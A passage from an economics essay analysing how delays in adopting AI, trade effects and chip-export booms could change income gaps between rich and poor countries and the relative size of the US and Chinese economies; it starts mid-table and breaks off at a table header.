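| 25 | 18.0% | 18.5% | 5.0 |

After 25 years, the lag leaves developing countries with about a fifth of the income they would otherwise have had. By the rule above, 16 extra points of growth for ten years, compounded continuously, multiply income by e^1.6, or 4.95. Developing countries' average income would still rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 with the lag, compared with about $108,000 without it. AI could therefore make poor countries five times as rich while leaving them further behind rich countries than they are today.

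Slow adoption would affect rankings most where a fast-growing poor country is about to pass a rich one. If Japan automated with the other leading economies and India followed ten years later, India would lose 160 points of growth relative to Japan over the 25 years. That would cancel out its growth advantage in the IMF's 2026 forecast, which is 6.3 points a year and would add up to 158 points if it lasted the whole period, which is doubtful. A ten-year lag could therefore keep India behind Japan, or put it behind again, for most of a generation.

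These results depend heavily on how fast the leaders eventually grow. The table below gives the final gap under other assumptions, again as the ratio of income without the lag to income with it.

| Leaders' final growth rate | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (top of Moll and Imas's baseline) | 1.2 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 7.7% (machines take over half the human tasks) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
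| 12.1% (three-quarters of them) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 18% (all of them) | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |

The 18% figure comes from Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation, and Latham-Proença acknowledges borrowing it rather than estimating it. In that simulation, each dollar of capital yields 50 cents of output a year, a tenth of the capital wears out each year, and the economy invests 56% of its output. If it invested only a fifth, as in the earlier examples, the investment would only replace the capital that wore out, and growth would be zero. To get the same boost later, poorer countries would have to invest the same share of their output, even though their households have less to save.

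### Would the followers ever finish?

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, objected that many countries never finish adopting a technology. Britain's income per person was roughly five times Mali's in 1800, based on estimates for West Africa, and is about 25 times as high today. Some people still lack electricity two generations or more after it became standard in rich countries. Andersen added that the few countries that did catch up began by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and that AI may remove this option by automating the same work.

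Latham-Proença agrees that the model is probably too optimistic here. Bad infrastructure, conflict or weak institutions could permanently limit how much a poor country automates, and the gap would then never stop widening. If machines took over only three-quarters of the human tasks in developing countries, growth there would level off almost six percentage points below the leaders', and the ratio of the leaders' income to theirs would rise by 80% every decade.

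Andersen's objection implies a larger gap, but another objection implies a much smaller one. If AI learned to do office work while robots remained bad at physical work, growth in rich countries would level off early. Poor countries, with their many young workers, could then specialise in exporting physical goods. Latham-Proença concedes that his main point would matter much less if physical work were not automated.

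The gap's path after year 25 is also uncertain. If growth stayed at 18% everywhere, the gap would stay about fivefold. If AI's boost to growth eventually faded, followers would still be getting it after it had ended for leaders, and the gap would close by itself. In the model, growth could also keep accelerating, which would widen the gap without limit. Coefficient Giving's essay argues that followers could catch up during fast growth, by growing faster than leaders, only if growth came mainly from ideas, which anyone can copy, rather than from machines that have to be bought.

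### How long have past lags been?

The choice of ten years rests mostly on Comin and Mestieri's estimates. These measure the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in each country, so Latham-Proença approximates the lag between early and late adopters by comparing the fastest tenth of countries with the slowest tenth.

| Technology | Median years from invention to arrival | Fastest tenth, at most | Slowest tenth, at least | Difference |
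|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 7 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Personal computers | 14 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Mobile phones | 16 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| All 25 technologies | 37 | 8 | 82 | 74 |

The last row mixes technologies from two centuries, so its difference partly reflects how much faster newer inventions have spread. Comin and Mestieri also found that although technologies have reached poor countries sooner, those countries have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them once they have them. On average, countries outside the West use the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones do. Smartphones went on sale early in Africa but took about 15 years to reach half of the people south of the Sahara.

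In an earlier version of their paper, Comin and Mestieri used a growth model to attribute 80% of the income divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820 to how technologies spread. The late arrival of technologies in poor countries explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains it in the twentieth. Latham-Proença therefore takes the lag of six to eight years for recent technologies and adds a few more years for less intensive use. This adjustment is rough because permanently using half as many machines affects a country differently from getting them all a few years late.

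Past adoption lags may also be a poor guide if AI is far more profitable than tractors or telephones were, because firms would have a stronger reason to adopt it early. But the prospect of profit does not help a firm that cannot get electricity, skilled staff or foreign currency. If machines were scarce worldwide, manufacturers would sell them first to countries with high wages, where buyers would pay more.

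### Who uses AI today?

AI has reached most countries quickly, but rich countries use it more. Microsoft uses anonymous data from its own software, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, to estimate the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in a given period. The first two columns come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and the third from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026).

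| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North (richer countries) | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Global South (poorer countries) | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| Difference in points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| North relative to South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 |

Measured in percentage points, AI use is growing almost twice as fast in the North as in the South, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide. Relative to where each group started, however, use grew by about 8% in both during 2025. The data are compatible with a constant lag, because two groups on the same S-curve a fixed number of years apart would also move apart in percentage points during the early stages. If use in the South keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach the North's early-2025 level in 2028 or 2029, which puts the South about three to five years behind.

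That is less than half of Latham-Proença's ten years, but the survey counts anyone who has used a chatbot. Someone in Benin who asks for advice on trading cryptocurrency (the essay's own example) counts as much as someone in Boston whose employer has automated its accounts department. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1%, while the United States ranks only 21st, at 31.3%, but this doesn't mean the Emirates get more than twice as much output from AI per worker. Coverage is also weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

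Income explains much of the variation in AI use between countries. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of AI use for 147 economies and found that it correlates strongly with GDP. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, the gap grows sharply in countries with a GDP per person below $20,000, and nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connections or devices that AI requires. Malawi and Laos use AI less than their income and internet access would predict, probably because AI systems work less well in local languages. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026), likewise finds that AI use broadens more slowly in countries where English is not an official language. Fan and Nguyen value the working time that AI currently saves at $2.7 trillion a year.

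The basic obstacles to adopting AI are physical. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). The Bank still estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in almost as large a share of jobs in developing countries (16.2%) as in high-income countries (18.7%), as reported in IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026). AI might entirely replace 4.5% of jobs in developing countries and 14.2% in high-income countries. The gap between countries should therefore be modest while AI mainly assists workers, and grow once it starts to replace them.

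### What if the leaders adopt AI slowly too?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change. On this view, a model that can do a nurse's paperwork does not change a hospital until regulators allow it and managers reorganise the work around it. Latham-Proença points out that electric motors took about forty years to take over American factories.

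Moll and Imas likewise expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags". They note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in the scenario labelled extreme. According to Latham-Proença's summary, their reasons besides slow diffusion are that most work is physical and that people spend more of their money on whatever remains scarce.

If the leading economies grow at 5% instead of 18%, a ten-year lag in adopting AI would leave a follower's income about a quarter lower than it would have been without the lag, rather than four-fifths lower. People therefore disagree about how much the lag matters mostly because they disagree about how fast the leading countries will grow.

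A slow transition to fast growth, by contrast, delays the gap without making it smaller. Suppose the leaders took 30 years instead of 15 to automate everything, and the lag stayed at ten years. After 25 years, a follower's income would be 2.7 times as high without the lag as with it, instead of five times. The ratio would still reach five, but only in year 40. The followers would have 15 more years to build power stations, train engineers and shorten their lag.

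In Latham-Proença's model, however, the speed at which machine costs fall determines both how quickly the leaders automate and how long the followers wait, so a slower fall lengthens both. If costs halved every six years instead of every three, the transition would take 30 years and the lag would grow to 20. The ratio would eventually reach about 24, but that would take 50 years. If costs halved every year and a half, the lag would shrink to five years and the final ratio to 2.2. A faster fall in costs would therefore produce an earlier but smaller gap if the leaders' final growth rate stayed the same. Cheaper machines would probably raise that rate, though, which would offset some of the reduction in the gap.

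### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

AI might shorten the lag by providing expertise that poor countries lack. A firm in Nigeria that cannot run a chemical plant because it lacks chemical engineers could ask an AI system how to do it. Latham-Proença considers this a reason for hope, but not enough to overcome high interest rates, cheap labour and missing infrastructure.

The formula for *D* indicates how much such help could achieve. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the cost disadvantage, halving the disadvantage always shortens the lag by one halving period, which is three years in the central case. If AI advice reduced a poor country's disadvantage from tenfold to fivefold, the lag would fall from ten years to seven and the final gap from five to about three. Cutting the lag to five years would require reducing the disadvantage by more than two-thirds.

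Poor countries may also lag because they have fewer jobs that firms can add AI to. The economist Daniel Björkegren, who wrote *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (2026) with David Lagakos and Mitchell VanVuren, observes in his essay *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* that firms in rich countries introduce AI by "grafting" it onto the jobs of people who already work with information. Managers, technicians and professionals make up 41% of workers in high-income countries, but under 10% in low- and middle-income ones. In poorer countries, fewer shops, clinics and schools keep digital records that an AI system could use. AI also helps little where a shortage of knowledge is not the main obstacle, and Björkegren doubts that millions of data scientists could do much for small farms.

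Latham-Proença also describes how poorer countries might move faster. A shopkeeper with little schooling could gain more from AI that handles a whole task, such as planning a marketing campaign, than from AI that reformats a spreadsheet for an analyst. AI that replaces professionals may therefore suit poor countries better than AI that helps them do their work, even though workers in rich countries fear it more. Opposition to AI may also be weaker in poor countries. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people and the United States has 37, so a medical chatbot in Kenya would compete with few doctors. In New York, a bill would restrict chatbots from giving advice that normally requires a licence. Latham-Proença accepts that strict rules in rich countries could narrow the gap, but he expects competition between the United States, China and Europe to keep their rules weak.

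There is some evidence that AI can spread quickly where earlier technology did not. At an OpenAI forum, Björkegren described how teachers in Sierra Leone who were given access to a chatbot through WhatsApp came to use it more than the web. Comin and Mestieri found that other recent technologies also arrived quickly. But fast arrival is weak evidence about output, because asking a question by phone costs almost nothing, while automating a farm or a factory requires buying equipment.

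AI may lengthen the lag if it mainly helps workers who are already skilled and firms that are already capable, or shorten it if it mainly makes new technology cheaper for everyone else to adopt. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF working paper, advise governments to monitor which effect is stronger. Even in the second case, adopters would still have to pay for machines. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, expects productive knowledge to come built into equipment such as self-driving tractors and warehouse robots, and considers the cost of importing this equipment the most important barrier.

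## Would trade spread the gains to countries that fall behind?

A country that is slow to adopt AI can still trade with countries that adopt it quickly. It can buy their goods as prices fall, and its investors can own shares in their companies. This usually makes the country richer, but it keeps its place in the ranking only if its income rises nearly as fast as theirs.

### More output at lower prices

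A country that produces far more of its specialities has to lower their prices to sell them all. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) uses this effect to explain why countries' relative incomes changed little between 1960 and 1990, even though some countries invested much more than others. In its model, output is proportional to capital, as it is under full automation, so without trade a country that saved more would outgrow the rest forever. With trade, the prices of its exports fall relative to those of its imports as it grows, so its customers abroad share in the gains.

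If a country's output rises by a factor *q* relative to everyone else's, their equations imply that the relative value of that output rises by

*q*^((ε−1)/ε),

where ε is the elasticity of substitution between countries' goods. When ε is high, buyers readily switch from one country's goods to another's, so a small price cut is enough to sell a lot more. The table shows what happens when a country's output quadruples relative to others'. The last column takes imports to be 30% of spending, as Acemoglu and Ventura do.

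| Elasticity between countries' goods | Price of its goods (before = 1) | Value of its output (before = 1) | What its income can buy at home (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 2.6 (Acemoglu and Ventura's estimate) | 0.59 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

At market exchange rates, the country looks only two or three times as large as before. At purchasing power parity it looks larger, because most of what its people buy is made domestically, where prices have fallen too. The dollar falls modestly in the IMF's simulations, which has a similar effect on America's ranking.

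Lower prices therefore mean a rival takes longer to overtake the leader at market exchange rates. A rival half the leader's size whose output grows 10 percentage points faster would catch up in 7 years at constant prices. With falling prices, it would take 14 years if the elasticity is 2 and just under 9 if it is 5.

Acemoglu and Ventura go further, arguing that in the long run all countries grow at the same rate, because falling export prices make investment less profitable in the fast-growing country and more profitable elsewhere. Good policies then make a country's economy larger but don't make it keep growing faster than others. With their preferred parameter values, a country where each dollar of investment went 10% further would end up with an economy 66% larger than that of an otherwise identical country.

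This adjustment is also slow. A country closes about 1.1% of the distance to its long-run position each year, so getting halfway takes around 60 years. Faster growth speeds this up, but by the same formula, getting halfway would still take 16 years if the world economy grew by 30% a year. Over a decade, the immediate fall in prices matters much more than the eventual slowdown in investment.

The evidence that growth lowers export prices is fairly thin. Between 1965 and 1985, countries that grew faster did not generally have worse terms of trade. Acemoglu and Ventura argue that two effects cancelled out, because making more of the same goods lowers their price, while better technology and new products raise what a country can charge. To separate these effects, they isolated the growth that came from countries starting out poor and still building up their capital. In a sample of 79 countries,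 each additional percentage point of such growth was associated with a fall of about 0.6 points a year in the terms of trade. The margin of error is wide, and they advise caution.

AI could weaken the effect further. Prices fall because a country makes more of the same products, and Acemoglu and Ventura assume that a growing country cannot keep adding new ones. In an extended version of their model, each new product needs a worker to run its production, so the size of the workforce limits how many products a country can make. AI workers would remove this limit, and a country with plenty of them could launch new products instead of making more of its old ones. If AI also made it easy for every country to make whatever its rivals make, goods would become closer substitutes and the elasticity would rise. A leader in AI might therefore lose less from falling prices than past fast growers did.

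### Cheap expertise and its owners

In the Heckscher–Ohlin model, a standard theory of trade, countries export goods that make heavy use of what they have plenty of. A country with many graduates exports software, and one with many workers but few graduates exports clothes. Because these goods sell at world prices, trade pushes pay for the same kind of work towards the same level everywhere. In the simplest version, rich countries are rich only because more of their people are skilled.

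A 2026 analysis applies this model to AI that can replace skilled workers but not unskilled ones. Skilled work becomes plentiful and pays less, while unskilled work pays more because producers need both kinds of work together. The rich North has more skilled workers than the poor South, so average wages converge. If the supply of AI is unlimited, skilled workers earn no more than unskilled ones.

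Although wages converge, total incomes in the North and South diverge because the analysis assumes that the North owns 80% of AI rents. These rents are the profits that owners of AI models, chips and data centres earn beyond the cost of providing the service. The South would have to own about two-thirds of the rents to prevent this divergence, but it now owns a low single-digit percentage of the world's AI capital.

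The South needs such a large share of AI rents because it has to divide them among far more people. Suppose that 80% of people live in the South, AI has made all wages equal, and half of world income consists of AI rents. If the North owns 80% of the rents, its average income is four times the South's. If the South owned two-thirds of the rents, the North's average income would still be 45% higher. Average incomes would be equal only if the South owned 80%.

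The threshold depends heavily on how unequal the world was initially. If the North had started out six times as rich, a fourfold gap would mean the South was catching up, even with only a fifth of the rents. But AI would be unlikely to equalize wages in such a world. Economists who study income differences between countries attribute only about half of them to skills, and the other causes would keep northern wages higher even if AI made skills worthless. The model is therefore better at showing that wages and rents have opposite effects on the gap than at showing which effect is larger.

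Competition could also remove the rents. If many companies sold similar AI, its price would fall towards the cost of running it, which is mostly electricity, and the gains would go to users. A country with no AI industry would then get cheap expertise without paying large profits to foreigners.

Other assumptions favour the South. If AI made skilled people more productive instead of replacing them, their pay would rise and northern wages would pull ahead. Wages would also diverge if machines mainly replaced unskilled workers, as they do in Alonso and colleagues' extended model. The analysis also leaves out growth and investment, so it cannot show whether a poor country could still move from simple products to more complex ones, as Japan and China did.

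### How a country can lose from progress elsewhere

In the Heckscher–Ohlin analysis, the South at least becomes richer in absolute terms. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes how it could instead become poorer. Many developing countries pay for their imports by exporting raw materials or goods made with a lot of cheap labour. If AI lets factories elsewhere use less raw material or labour, the prices of those exports fall.

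In their model of labour-saving AI, the world produces its output from capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y* = *K*^α × *L*^(1−α).

A developing country has only labour to sell, so its income depends on the wage. The wage is output per worker times 1 − α, where α is capital's share of output. Automation raises α because capital takes over some of the workers' tasks. World output rises, but workers get a smaller share of it. A small rise in α lowers wages if there are fewer than e^(1/(1−α)) units of capital per worker, which is about 4.5 units when α is a third.

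Suppose automation raises α, capital's share of income, from a third to a half. With 10 units of capital per worker, world output rises by 47% and wages by 10%, so the developing country gains a little. With 2 units per worker, world output rises by only 12% and wages fall by 16%. The country loses when machines are good enough to replace its workers but not productive enough to make the world much richer. Its government cannot compensate those workers by taxing the winners, who live abroad.

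These losses may be temporary. Higher profits encourage people to build more machines, and wages eventually rise above their earlier level if capital and labour are the only inputs and interest rates return to where they were. Wages can fail to do so when land or raw materials are scarce. If machines can replace people completely, Korinek and Stiglitz find that in the long run all the gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources. Under full automation, a country with large mineral deposits could therefore gain more from trade than one with a large workforce. However, AI might also find ways to use less of those minerals, and Korinek and Stiglitz warn that oil exporters in particular could suffer badly.

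Losing these markets would most hurt the countries that are now catching up. Poorer countries have on average grown faster than richer ones since 2000, according to the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*. Korinek and Stiglitz think AI could stop or reverse this trend in countries that still rely on cheap labour. They think China could be among the winners because its exports no longer depend on cheap labour.

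### Who receives the income

Korinek and Stiglitz also expect AI to create winner-takes-all markets. Software costs very little to copy, so a company whose AI is slightly better than its competitors' can serve the whole world. The profits go to the company's owners no matter where the AI runs, so a country's GNI can be very different from its GDP.

Suppose a foreign company builds a data centre in a developing country and sells $10 billion of AI services from it each year. It pays $2 billion for local workers, land and electricity and keeps the rest as profit. Ignoring taxes, wear on equipment and imported supplies, the host country's GDP rises by $10 billion but its GNI by only $2 billion. If customers later pay twice as much for the services, GDP rises by another $10 billion while GNI hardly changes, because the company's local costs haven't changed. If the data centre has to pay its foreign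 parent a fee for using the AI model, that fee counts as an import, which moves much of the additional GDP abroad too.

Foreign ownership can also help a country that falls behind. Suppose two countries each produce 100, and then one's output quadruples while the other's stays the same. If investors in the slower country own a fifth of the faster country's capital, and 60% of the faster country's income goes to capital, they receive 48 a year. The faster country then has a GDP of 400 and a GNI of 352, while the slower country has a GDP of 100 and a GNI of 148. The faster country's economy is four times as large by GDP but only 2.4 times as large by GNI. The two countries would have equal GNI if investors in the slower one owned five-eighths of the faster one's capital.

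These investments also help the leader grow and leave the followers less to invest at home, as in Alonso and colleagues' model. Capital flows are therefore likely to widen the gap in GDP while returning part of the income to the followers. The payments will continue only if the leader's government allows them, which is far from certain if that government is already restricting trade to preserve its lead.

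### Forecasts of AI's effect on trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *World Trade Report 2025* projects that AI could make world trade 34% to 37% larger by 2040 than it would otherwise be. World GDP would be 12% to 13% larger, according to Reuters' *AI set to transform global trade, says World Trade Organization report* (2025). That is about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. Trade would grow more than output because AI would lower trade costs as well as raise productivity.

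The WTO's scenarios differ in how far poorer countries catch up with richer ones in technology. World totals barely change between scenarios, so they are a poor guide to how the gains are divided among countries. The WTO warns that AI could widen economic divides without adequate policies.

### What the chip exporters have gained

The current AI boom is an early test of these effects. When an American company buys Taiwanese servers for a data centre, the purchase counts as American investment, but statisticians subtract the servers from American GDP as imports and count their production towards Taiwan's GDP.

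Taiwan's economy grew by 8.76% in 2025, according to Cedar News' *Taiwan raises 2026 GDP growth projection to 13.28% on strong AI demand* (2026). In November 2026, its statistics agency reported third-quarter growth of 14.39% and forecast growth of 13.28% for 2026 and 6.51% for 2027. The 2026 figure would be the highest since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026).

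Taiwan's economy would grow by 31% from 2025 through 2027. An economy growing at 2.3% a year, the forecast for the United States, would grow by 7% in that time, so Taiwan could overtake such an economy that started out 23% larger. Taiwan is small and may not keep up this pace, but its growth rate in 2026 is about 11 percentage points higher than that of the United States, a wider gap than the one between China and Japan during China's boom. A rich economy that doesn't lead in AI can evidently grow that fast for a year or two by supplying what the AI leaders need.

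South Korea's gains came mostly through prices. Its GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was only 3.4% higher than a year earlier, and semiconductors drove about half the growth, according to 凤凰网's *韩国GDP创季度新高* (2026). But real gross domestic income, which measures what the country's output can buy, rose 18.8%, the fastest rise in nearly 49 years. Xinhua's *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3* (2026) attributes this to soaring chip prices, which improved the country's terms of trade. Each unit of Korean output could buy about 15% more than a year earlier.

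In Acemoglu and Ventura's data for 1965 to 1985, South Korea and Taiwan were among the countries whose terms of trade worsened as they grew. They now benefit from the opposite effect. 卡優新聞網's *經濟成長率大幅上調 今年破13％明年6.51％* (2026) reports that shortages of memory chips and other components, which both countries sell, have pushed up export prices. Higher export prices also raise a country's GDP in dollars, so at market exchange rates South Korea could climb the ranking by much more than its growth rate suggests, and fall back just as fast if chip prices drop.

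The Bank of Korea expects the boom to continue for now. It forecasts growth of 3.9% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027, and the value of exports in October 2026 was 93.7% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's central bank raises 2027 growth forecast to 4.1 pct* (2026). The bank also expects chip production to expand in 2027 and prices to rise more slowly. As new factories open, the shortages should ease, and higher chip output will again lower prices. Analysts cited in Euronews' *AI chip boom tripled South Korea's economic growth in third quarter* (2026) warn that a slowdown in global spending on AI would hit the country hard.

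Some of the gains reach other countries through imports. Taiwan's factories need foreign parts and machinery, so it expects goods imports in the last quarter of 2026 to be 54% higher than a year earlier, compared with 48% for exports. South Korea is also importing more chipmaking equipment. Within both countries, the gains have spread less evenly. Korean households spent slightly less in the third quarter than in the second, although the central bank expects chipmakers' dividends and bonuses to raise household incomes soon. In Taiwan, the gains are concentrated among AI-related suppliers, according to the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, as reported in EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026).

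Demand for AI hardware has so far brought exceptional growth to a few exporters, but there is little sign of a boom outside the supply chain. *Don't expect the rising tide of AI to lift all boats* (Rowley, 2026) cites the IMF's July forecast of 3% world growth for 2026, down from an average of 3.5% in the previous two years. War in the Middle East has held growth back, so the lower forecast is not evidence that the AI boom harmed anyone.

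### When trade can preserve the ranking

Trade is most likely to preserve the ranking when the fast-growing country makes more of the same goods and its boom ends early. If a rival starts at half the leader's size and its output grows 10 percentage points faster for ten years, its economy ends up 36% larger than the leader's by volume. At market exchange rates, with an elasticity of 2, lower prices leave it at 82% of the leader's size. With Acemoglu and Ventura's estimate of 2.6, it reaches 93% and would need a little over one more year of the same growth to catch up. With an elasticity of 5, it is 11% larger than the leader.

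A country can also keep its relative economic size by selling something the fast grower cannot do without. But if exports make up 30% of its output, their price would have to rise by about a third every year, relative to the price of imports, to offset a 10-percentage-point growth gap. South Korea has had a year of gains on that scale, but buyers who faced such increases for a decade would have a strong reason to build their own factories or find a substitute.

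Most countries have no such bottleneck to sell and would gain mainly from cheaper imports. Suppose a leader's output quadruples relative to everyone else's and the price of its goods halves, as in the first row of the table above. A country that spends 15% of its income on those goods can buy about 11% more in total. Its people are better off, but the leader's economy has doubled relative to theirs.

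## Could AI decide whether the United States or China has the larger economy?

The United States has the larger economy at market exchange rates and China has the larger one at PPP, so AI could change the ranking in either direction. The IMF's October 2026 forecasts, collected in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), put American GDP for the year at $32.64 trillion, 51% more than China's $21.55 trillion. At PPP, the IMF puts Chinese GDP at $44.6 trillion, 36% more than that of the United States.

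The table shows the growth gap needed, in percentage points a year, calculated from these figures with the overtaking formula. Doubling a lead means going from 51% larger to 103% larger at market rates, or from 36% to 73% at PPP.

| Change in relative size | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rates: China draws level | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Market rates: the United States doubles its lead | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
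| PPP: the United States draws level | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| PPP: China doubles its lead | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

China's economy grows about 2.2 percentage points a year faster than that of the United States. If that continued, and prices and the exchange rate kept pace with each other, China would match the American economy in size at market exchange rates in 19 years without AI. AI would have to add about 2 points a year more to China's growth than to America's for China to catch up in ten years. For the United States to double its lead in ten years, AI would have to add about 5 points a year more to American growth than to Chinese growth.

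Conventional forecasts of AI's effect are far below this. In the IMF's high case, the United States gains 1.8% on China over a decade. The IMF's estimate of China's GDP as a share of America's changed by more than that in six months, from 64% in April 2026 to 66% in October.

PPP comparisons are even less stable, because they rest on price surveys that statisticians conduct only every few years. *Europe, the US, and China* (Frankel, 2026) reports that successive surveys changed the estimate of China's GDP by −40%, +21%, −16% and +5%. Another 16% cut would reduce China's lead from 36% to 15%, and another 40% cut would put the United States first.

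### Why the predicted date keeps moving

Forecasters have often named a year in which China's economy would pass that of the United States in dollar terms, and then changed it. In 2003 Goldman Sachs expected this to happen around 2040. By the end of that decade its forecast was 2027, and in 2022 it was about 2035. In 2020 Britain's Centre for Economics and Business Research predicted 2028, and two years later it predicted 2036.

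Much of this movement comes from extending recent trends. China's GDP in dollars rose from 41% of America's in 2010 to 62% in 2015, and a forecast that extended that rate of increase would have had the two economies level in 2021. Instead, China reached 71% in 2020 and fell back to 64% in 2025. Its output grew faster than America's over those five years, but American prices rose much more than Chinese prices, and the yuan did not rise to offset the difference.

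China's relative gain between 2010 and 2015 was almost exactly what it would need to catch up with the United States now. Part of that gain came from a stronger yuan and rising Chinese prices. China could therefore overtake the United States quickly in dollar terms without explosive growth, but the yuan would have to strengthen again. If faster growth instead lowered China's export prices, as in Acemoglu and Ventura's model, the ten-year gap in the table would rise from 4.2 points to 6.7.

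Frankel thinks China may not pass the United States for many decades, if ever, because its population has peaked and its productivity growth has slowed. A simple calculation supports the possibility that it never will. If China's present growth advantage shrank by 0.1 percentage points each year, it would disappear after 22 years, when China's economy would be 84% the size of America's.

Anadolu's *World's largest economies*, an infographic from December 2026, still gives a more confident forecast, by a group called BRICS+ Thinking, that China will be ahead by 2050 with a GDP of $46.9 trillion. China would be ahead at that size only if American GDP grew by no more than 1.5% a year until then. At the 2.3% that the IMF expects for 2026, American GDP would reach $56 trillion.

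### What AI has added so far

Estimates of AI's contribution to American growth range from about a tenth of a percentage point a year to 1.3 points, mostly because economists count different things. The highest, from the Council of Economic Advisers, is an annualised rate for the first half of 2025, so it amounts to about 0.65% of GDP. It also appears to count all spending on AI, including imported equipment.

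Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the same Council under President Obama, did a similar calculation at the time. He found that without investment in data centres and information technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in that half-year, according to *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025). This sort of accounting measures how much of the growth in spending went on technology, not how large the economy would have been if companies had never built the data centres.

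Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, tries to answer that second question with the Federal Reserve's main economic model and gets a much smaller number. By the third quarter of 2026, Americans were spending about 2.5% of GDP on data centres and their equipment. That was 1.3% of GDP above the 2015–2022 trend, and Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. Imports do not add to GDP, so only about a quarter of the extra spending, or roughly 0.3% of GDP, counts directly.

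In the full model, the extra demand also leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. The final estimated effect on GDP is still about 0.3% over a little more than two years, or only 0.13 points of growth a year. Higher share prices also encourage households to spend more, which brings the total effect to 0.6%. If the data-centre boom ended and those share gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a point the next year and a quarter of a point the year after.

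Other economists at the Federal Reserve have produced an estimate between Furman's and the Council's. They estimate that AI added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annualised rate of 2.1%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Their estimate covers only that quarter and includes software and power infrastructure. Net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points from growth.

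These estimates all cover the effect of building AI, and the gains from using it have hardly begun to appear. Furman sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in American productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

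Lu Zhe, chief economist at Soochow Securities, estimates in *AI如何拉动中国经济？* (2026) that AI adds 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to China's annual growth in 2025 and 2026. The lower figure combines AI investment with its effect on trade. The higher figure multiplies the AI industry's growth by about two to include its suppliers and customers. Unlike Furman's model, it does not account for other activity that the boom displaces.

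China also gains from AI spending abroad, as Taiwan and South Korea do. In the first four months of 2026, China's exports of AI-related products rose 36.9% from a year earlier and accounted for 43.6% of the growth in its total exports, according to Lu.

Lu attributes less than 10% of China's recent growth to AI, compared with 15% to 20% of America's. China's economy is growing about twice as fast, so AI's contribution is similar in both countries, at less than half a percentage point a year. On these figures, AI has barely changed the growth gap between them. Even with a growth advantage of half a point a year, China would take 83 years to catch up with the United States at market exchange rates.

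### Knowledge work or physical production?

The strongest reason to expect the United States to pull further ahead is how much it is investing. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects $10.3 trillion of investment in American data centres and their power supply between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country invested during its canal, railway or highway booms. Five technology companies plan to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time exceeds the cash their businesses generate. Lu says Chinese companies spend far less because they aim to use computing power efficiently rather than build as much of it as possible.

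The United States also has the leading models and more people in jobs that AI can do, so Cerutti and colleagues estimate a larger productivity gain for it than for China.

China's advantage is in making things. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and produces close to 30% of the world's manufactured goods, compared with about 17% for the United States. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

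Which of these advantages matters more depends on what limits output once AI is cheap. Suppose two countries need both knowledge work and physical production, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, as in the earlier bottleneck example. The "office country" has two units of knowledge work and one of physical production, and the "factory country" has the reverse. The table shows their output when AI supplies unlimited knowledge work to one, both or neither.

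| Who has unlimited AI | Office country's output | Factory country's output |
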